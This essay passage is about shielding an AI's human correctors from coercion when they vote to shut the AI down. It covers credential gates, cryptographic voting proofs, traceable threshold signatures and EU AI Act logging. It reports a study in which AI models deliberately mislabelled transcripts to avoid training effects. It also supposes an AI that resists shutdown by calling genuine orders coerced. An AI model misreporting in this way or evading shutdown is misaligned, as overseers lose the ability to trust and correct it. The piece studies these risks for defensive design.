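An AI that could recognise coerced commands could protect Ruth by ignoring a shutdown order that Karl forced her to give. But an AI that wanted to keep running could also ignore her genuine orders by claiming they were coerced. In Thornley's terms, this is another way to prevent a shutdown, and it takes the AI almost no effort. An AI that preferred to shut down would instead be tempted to accept an order it knew Karl had forced.

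The gate applies a fixed rule that voids any command whose credential is not on the list. The rule applies equally to a command that would shut the AI down and one that would change an unimportant setting, whereas an AI's judgement may depend on whether it likes the command. The council can also test the rule in advance.

Lynch and colleagues found this kind of bias in a related task. They asked AI models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the prompt said that transcripts with this label would be used to train future models not to refuse. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt instead said that the "compliant" label would have that effect, the figure fell to 3.3% on the same transcripts.

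A stricter definition of compliance reduced Claude Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels from 85.6% to 6.7%, but the model gave no valid label in 75.6% of calls, mostly because it refused to choose. When the researchers kept the original definition and let models decline to label, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time. In one response under the stricter definition, it argued that the refusing model had obeyed its "genuine operator", meaning Anthropic. An AI could similarly ignore the council's order while claiming to obey what the council really wanted.

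The researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, and four models from other developers mislabelled only 1.1% to 14.4% of them in the original test. Although none of the models was deciding whether to accept its own shutdown, the experiment shows that a model can read a case correctly and misreport it to avoid the consequences.

Developers' published rules discourage this kind of independent action. OpenAI's Model Spec, which Lynch and colleagues quote, prohibits a model from pursuing additional goals, including "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality". Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may raise concerns or decline a task, but should not deceive or sabotage the people it answers to. An AI that follows either document and suspects Karl of coercing Ruth should therefore object openly.

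An open refusal is the safe choice for many tasks, but refusing to shut down keeps the AI running and tells Karl that his plan has failed while he still holds Ruth's family. Silently ignoring the command would hide the refusal from him but also deceive the council. Voiding the command at the gate avoids this conflict, because the correctors agreed to the rule beforehand and the AI never receives it.

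The council could require the AI to accept every shutdown or restriction that came through the gate, but let it decline new powers if it suspected coercion. If Karl forced through a correction that loosened the AI's restrictions, the AI could leave them in place and ask the council to vote again. The gate and the voting threshold would still have to prevent coerced shutdowns. The council would also need to classify corrections carefully, since exempting Karl's network from monitoring could look like a restriction on the AI while giving him more freedom.

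To judge duress well, the AI would also need to know a lot about its correctors, including how Ruth sounds when she is frightened and where her family is. An AI that wanted to coerce her would need the same information.

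## Public audit of secret corrections

A gate that hides the correctors' choices from the AI hides them from the public too. Suppose the grid's AI stops at six one evening, and the operators announce that Ruth's council of twelve voted for the shutdown. Everyone else has only the operators' word for it. They might ask for three kinds of evidence:

- proof that the gate counted every valid command and nothing else
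- proof to each corrector that her own command counted
- the names of the correctors who ordered the shutdown

Voting researchers call the first of these *universal verifiability*, which Keeler and Smyth define as anyone's ability to check that an outcome matches the votes in the collected ballots. It is compatible with coercion resistance if correctors have a private channel. A corrector can safely have proof about her own command only if she cannot pass it on to Karl. Publishing names destroys coercion resistance, even if the council waits years to do it.

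### Two impossibility results

In *On Some Incompatible Properties of Voting Schemes*, Chevallier-Mames, Fouque and colleagues prove that universal verifiability rules out two other properties under ordinary conditions. They assume that the result gives the number of votes for each option, that the authorities can tell from the bulletin board who voted, and that all communication between a voter and the authorities is public.

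The first property, *unconditional privacy*, means that the board never reveals more than the result does, even to someone with unlimited computing power. Suppose nine correctors vote and five approve. An attacker with unlimited computing power can learn Ruth's vote by removing her entry and working out the result for the other eight. Those eight entries would have made a valid vote on their own, so the public check accepts exactly one total for them. Ruth approved if that total is four and rejected if it is five.

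This attack fails if the check requires an entry from every registered voter, because nobody can then leave one out. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues consider such a rule unrealistic because it would make elections easy to block. A council with compulsory weekly messages nearly meets the condition. But in the earlier example, where each of twelve correctors missed 2% of weeks, the rule would leave about one week in five without a valid result.

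The other property is receipt-freeness. Without private channels, Ruth's entry depends only on her identity, her choice, her random numbers and public information. Verifiability requires the entry to stand for only one choice. If she reveals her random numbers, Karl can repeat the calculation and confirm what she chose, so the numbers are a receipt.

Later schemes offer weaker privacy or add a private channel. In most of them, a future computer might be able to decrypt the board. Chevallier-Mames and colleagues also describe a scheme that hides votes unconditionally from other voters, but not from the authorities if they all collude. The fake-credential protocol of 2005 uses a private channel at registration. Ruth can still use her random numbers to prove what she posted, but not that the credential in the entry was real.

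Chevallier-Mames and colleagues suggest that unconditional privacy matters more in national elections and receipt-freeness more in company boards, where a shareholder with 40% of the votes might try to buy another 10%. A council of correctors is closer to a board, and a receipt would help Karl tonight, so giving up unconditional privacy seems the better choice. The council could show the encrypted entries only to inspectors from rival organisations, which would reduce the risk of someone decrypting them later, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspectors.

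### Proving that the gate counted correctly

With the 2005 protocol, the board already holds the list of encrypted credentials and every encrypted entry. To let the public check the count, the gate adds three kinds of proof:

- Each mixing server proves that it added, dropped and changed nothing when it shuffled the entries.
- The trustees prove the result of each comparison between credentials.
- They also prove that they decrypted the result correctly.

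Anyone can check that the output of each step is the input of the next, so a valid command cannot disappear and a fake cannot enter the count. The trustees make their comparisons after the shuffle, so nobody can tell who sent the commands they discard.

The proof for a comparison is short. In the earlier example with the prime 23, dividing a fake credential by a real one gave the pair (6, 9), which the trustees disguised by raising both parts to the secret power 3. That gives (9, 16). They have to show that they used the same power on both parts without revealing it:

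- They pick a random number, say 4, and publish 6⁴ = 8 and 9⁴ = 6.
- They receive a random challenge, say 2, and answer with 4 + 2 × 3 = 10.
- Anyone can then check that 6¹⁰ = 8 × 9² = 4 and that 9¹⁰ = 6 × 16² = 18, all modulo 23.

The trustees must also show that the power was not 0, because a power of 0 would turn every ratio into 1 and make every fake credential look real.

These proofs reveal how many entries the trustees discarded. If the council used CHide to hide that number, the trustees would instead prove statements about encrypted results, ending with a proof of whether the hidden total reached seven.

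The evidence covers only the gate's decision. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the AI received the same correction and carried it out.

### Checking one's own command

Ali and Murray describe how the cryptographer David Chaum brought back voting receipts in 2004 in a form that reveals nothing to a coercer. In his system, Votegrity, a machine prints two strips of paper that show the voter's choice only when stacked. The voter takes one strip home, and the machine shreds the other. Her strip looks random by itself, but she can check it against a copy on a public website and complain if the copy is missing or different.

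Ruth's check has three parts. Her device must encrypt the command she chose, the encrypted entry must reach the board, and her credential must be valid.

After the device shows a corrector her encrypted command, she can either send it or challenge it. If she challenges it, the device has to reveal the random number it used, and another computer can repeat the encryption to check that the command contains her choice. She then discards that command and makes a new one, so the revealed number can't serve as a receipt for the command she sends. If faulty software encrypted the wrong choice for five correctors, and each tossed a coin to decide whether to challenge, there is only about a 3% chance that all five would miss it. Ali and Murray report that very few voters in trials carried out such checks, but a council can require them.

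Ruth can confirm that her entry arrived by finding it on the board. The gate could also sign an acknowledgement for each entry, which would support a complaint if the entry went missing. Karl could demand to see the acknowledgement, but it would look the same whether the credential was real or fake.

The public proofs show that every entry with a valid credential counted. Ruth's only evidence that her credential is valid is that, in the registration booth, she saw the kiosk print its first code before she chose an envelope. She can therefore convince herself that her command counted, but she cannot convince Karl.

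### What the proofs leave to trust

Public checks are much better at exposing a false count than a breach of secrecy:

| Who or what | Cheating that the checks can expose | Cheating that they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Registrars | Adding an invented corrector to the list | Keeping a copy of Ruth's credential |
| Mixing servers | Changing or dropping entries | Pooling their shuffles to trace entries |
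| Trustees | Announcing a false result | Decrypting individual commands, if three of the five collude |
| Correctors' devices | Changing a command, if the corrector challenges the device | Sending Karl a copy of it |
| Checking software | Accepting a false proof, if someone runs a different program | Making an error that every program shares |

Anyone could prove from the board that the trustees had announced a false result, but nobody could tell from it if three of them had sold Karl every command. The council therefore needs trustees who distrust each other.

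Few citizens could check a zero-knowledge proof themselves. According to Ali and Murray, voters' inability to see what a voting machine is doing was fundamental to the 2009 decision by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that declared electronic voting unconstitutional. Published proofs let citizens choose which experts to believe, but most people would still rely on experts.

### Naming a corrector who was wrong

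Suppose an inquiry finds that the shutdown was unnecessary and that several patients died because of it. The proofs show that at least seven of the twelve correctors approved it, but not which ones, so nobody can dismiss or prosecute those responsible without risking punishing up to five people who voted against it.

Other institutions have dealt with this problem differently. Juries in England deliberate in secret, and disclosing what jurors said is normally a crime. The legal system relies on appeals to correct bad verdicts instead of punishing the jurors. Legislators usually vote in public on important bills so that voters can hold them responsible, but this also lets party leaders and donors check whether they voted as told. The Bank of England used to wait about two weeks after an interest-rate decision before publishing how each committee member had voted.

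Delayed publication still gives a patient coercer all the evidence he needs. Karl can tell Ruth that he will read the records when they come out and punish her then. Suppose the council publishes names after five years, and each year there is a 20% chance that Karl dies, goes to prison or loses interest. The chance that he can still carry out his threat is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, and this is also δ if the council leaks nothing else. With v = 10, any punishment above about 31 could deter her. The council would have to wait 52 years to get δ below the 0.00001 required in the kidnapping example, and a state might still be waiting to punish her then.

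Waiting until Ruth's death to publish would not protect her children. Even a promise of permanent secrecy might fail, because a later government could order the council to open its records. The council should therefore destroy any record that links correctors to their commands.

Of the three models, the jury suits correctors best because it puts the scrutiny on the decision. The council could publish its reasons for each correction, and a court could review them and order a restart. The government could replace the whole council after a serious mistake. That would be unfair to members who had voted against the shutdown, but less harmful than giving Karl their names. Unlike jurors, who serve briefly, a bad corrector could do harm for years, which is a reason for short terms of office.

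### Signatures that a tracing authority can open

Cryptography can let an investigator see who approved a correction while hiding this from the public. A *threshold signature* is a digital signature that a group can produce only if enough of its members take part. Ordinary versions reveal either all the signers or none. In 2022, Boneh and Komlo introduced a third kind, called TAPS, in *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*.

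Suppose seven of the twelve correctors must sign a correction. In the basic design, they send their partial signatures to a *combiner*, which assembles them into a signature that identifies all seven. The combiner encrypts this signature and publishes it with a zero-knowledge proof that it is valid. Anyone can confirm that enough correctors signed, but only someone with a secret *tracing key* can find out who they were. A dishonest group cannot make the tracing procedure identify someone who did not sign as a signer.

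The council could keep the tracing key offline and use it only if a court found that a shutdown had been wrongful. Boneh and Komlo note that several people can hold shares of the key. With five holders, any four of whom could open a signature, Karl would get the names about 0.05% of the time if each holder independently had a 10% chance of giving in to him, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. But two holders could also block a legitimate inquiry by refusing to cooperate. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability via Secretly Designated Witnesses* criticises the original design for leaving tracing unrestrained, and proposes hidden witnesses to the procedure.

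TAPS protects privacy, but it is not coercion resistant. In the efficient versions, each corrector has a public key, so Karl could check whether the secret key Ruth gave him was genuine. The combiner also learns who signed. Boneh and Komlo say that signers may be able to use their random numbers from the signing process to recognise a signature they helped make. This could help Karl confirm that Ruth had obeyed an order to sign. They suggest a way for the combiner to prevent this but leave it to future work.

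Adding a tracing key to a coercion-resistant protocol would bring back part of the threat. If Ruth thinks there is a 5% chance that an inquiry will open the signature and that Karl will learn the names, δ is at least 0.05. With v = 10, a punishment above 200 could deter her. If the coercer is a state that controls the courts, it can order the trace itself. A trace shows that Ruth signed, but not whether she made a bad decision or Karl forced her, so an inquiry could punish his victim.

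### Publishing how much coercion took place

The council could instead settle for coercion evidence, the weaker goal mentioned earlier. *Caveat Coercitor*, by Grewal, Ryan and colleagues, describes a voting system that produces it. If several votes cast with one credential are all for the same candidate, the system counts one of them. If they are for different candidates, it counts none and adds one to a published total of suspect credentials.

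Ruth could therefore give Karl her real credential. If he posts "continue" and she posts "shut down", the two commands cancel each other. At most, he can remove her vote. She doesn't have to invent a fake credential or lie about one, and the registrar could send her the real one by mail. The system also detects *silent coercion*, in which someone uses a stolen credential without the owner's knowledge. But it still requires an anonymous channel, a trustworthy device, and at least one honest mixing server and one honest trustee.

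In an illustration by Grewal and colleagues, about 4.2 million of 48.8 million credentials, or 8.7%, were used to vote for more than one candidate. Officials discard those votes and check whether they could have changed the winner. If they could not, the result stands and the coercer gains nothing.

The published total includes only coercion that the victim resisted. If Ruth is too frightened to post "shut down", the only vote sent with her credential is Karl's "continue". The gate counts it as a normal vote, and the total stays at zero. Grewal and colleagues assume that coerced voters will still vote as they wish, which is a strong assumption when the coercer is holding a voter's daughter hostage.

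In an election, other voters' conflicting ballots would hide Ruth's, but in a small council her commands may be the only ones that conflict. The total is then zero if she obeys Karl and one if she defies him, so δ is 1. The council could add a random number of decoy credentials with conflicting commands, but then only an investigator who knew the number of decoys could work out from the published total how much coercion there had been.

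Discarded votes are also more likely to matter in a council. Suppose seven of the twelve correctors must approve, and each is equally likely to vote either way. If one vote is discarded, the remaining votes fail to settle the outcome 23% of the time. If three are discarded, this rises to 66%.

A dishonest corrector could fake coercion by posting two conflicting commands herself, which would make the gate report a suspect credential. If the council repeated the vote whenever suspect credentials could have changed the outcome, she could keep delaying a shutdown in a close vote. Grewal and colleagues acknowledge this danger and suggest making it an offence to vote deliberately for two candidates, or using other evidence to estimate how much of the apparent coercion is real. The offence would be hard to enforce, because a faker and a victim leave identical records and the system hides who they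 are.

A council could instead count every cancelled vote the same way, for example as approval of a pause. A corrector who faked coercion would then have no more influence than if she had voted for the pause. However, a coercer who stole seven credentials could cause a pause.

### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow automatic logging of events throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists critical infrastructure among the areas the high-risk rules cover, so they could apply to an AI that runs a power grid.

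Regulators cannot enforce these duties yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. Under the new timetable, the duties apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that regulators can enforce an obligation under European law from its application date, which often comes after a transition period that starts when the law enters into force. According to Legal 500, the rules will generally cover a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly.

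*Article 12* of the Act requires logs for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, to identify the people who verified a match, but the Act does not require every log to name the people who oversee the AI. For a grid, the AI's log could record that a valid shutdown command arrived from the gate at six o'clock and include the public proof. That would document the event without naming a corrector, although regulators have not ruled on such an arrangement.

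Some researchers want logs to cover more than inputs, outputs and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording only these is not enough to comply with Article 12, because many failures arise from the way people delegate to AI systems and oversee them. If regulators required logs of how each person exercised oversight, they would learn more about mistakes, but a coercer who obtained the logs could check whether Ruth had obeyed. Companies would also have to keep their logs for at least six months, according to a reading of the Act by Flux Point Studios, a software vendor.

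A council could meet both needs better by recording the gate's work in detail and the correctors' actions as little as possible. It would have to take the same care with ordinary building records. If Karl had ordered Ruth to abstain, he could work out that she had disobeyed from a door log that placed her alone in the voting booth at 3:02 and a terminal log that showed an entry at 3:03.
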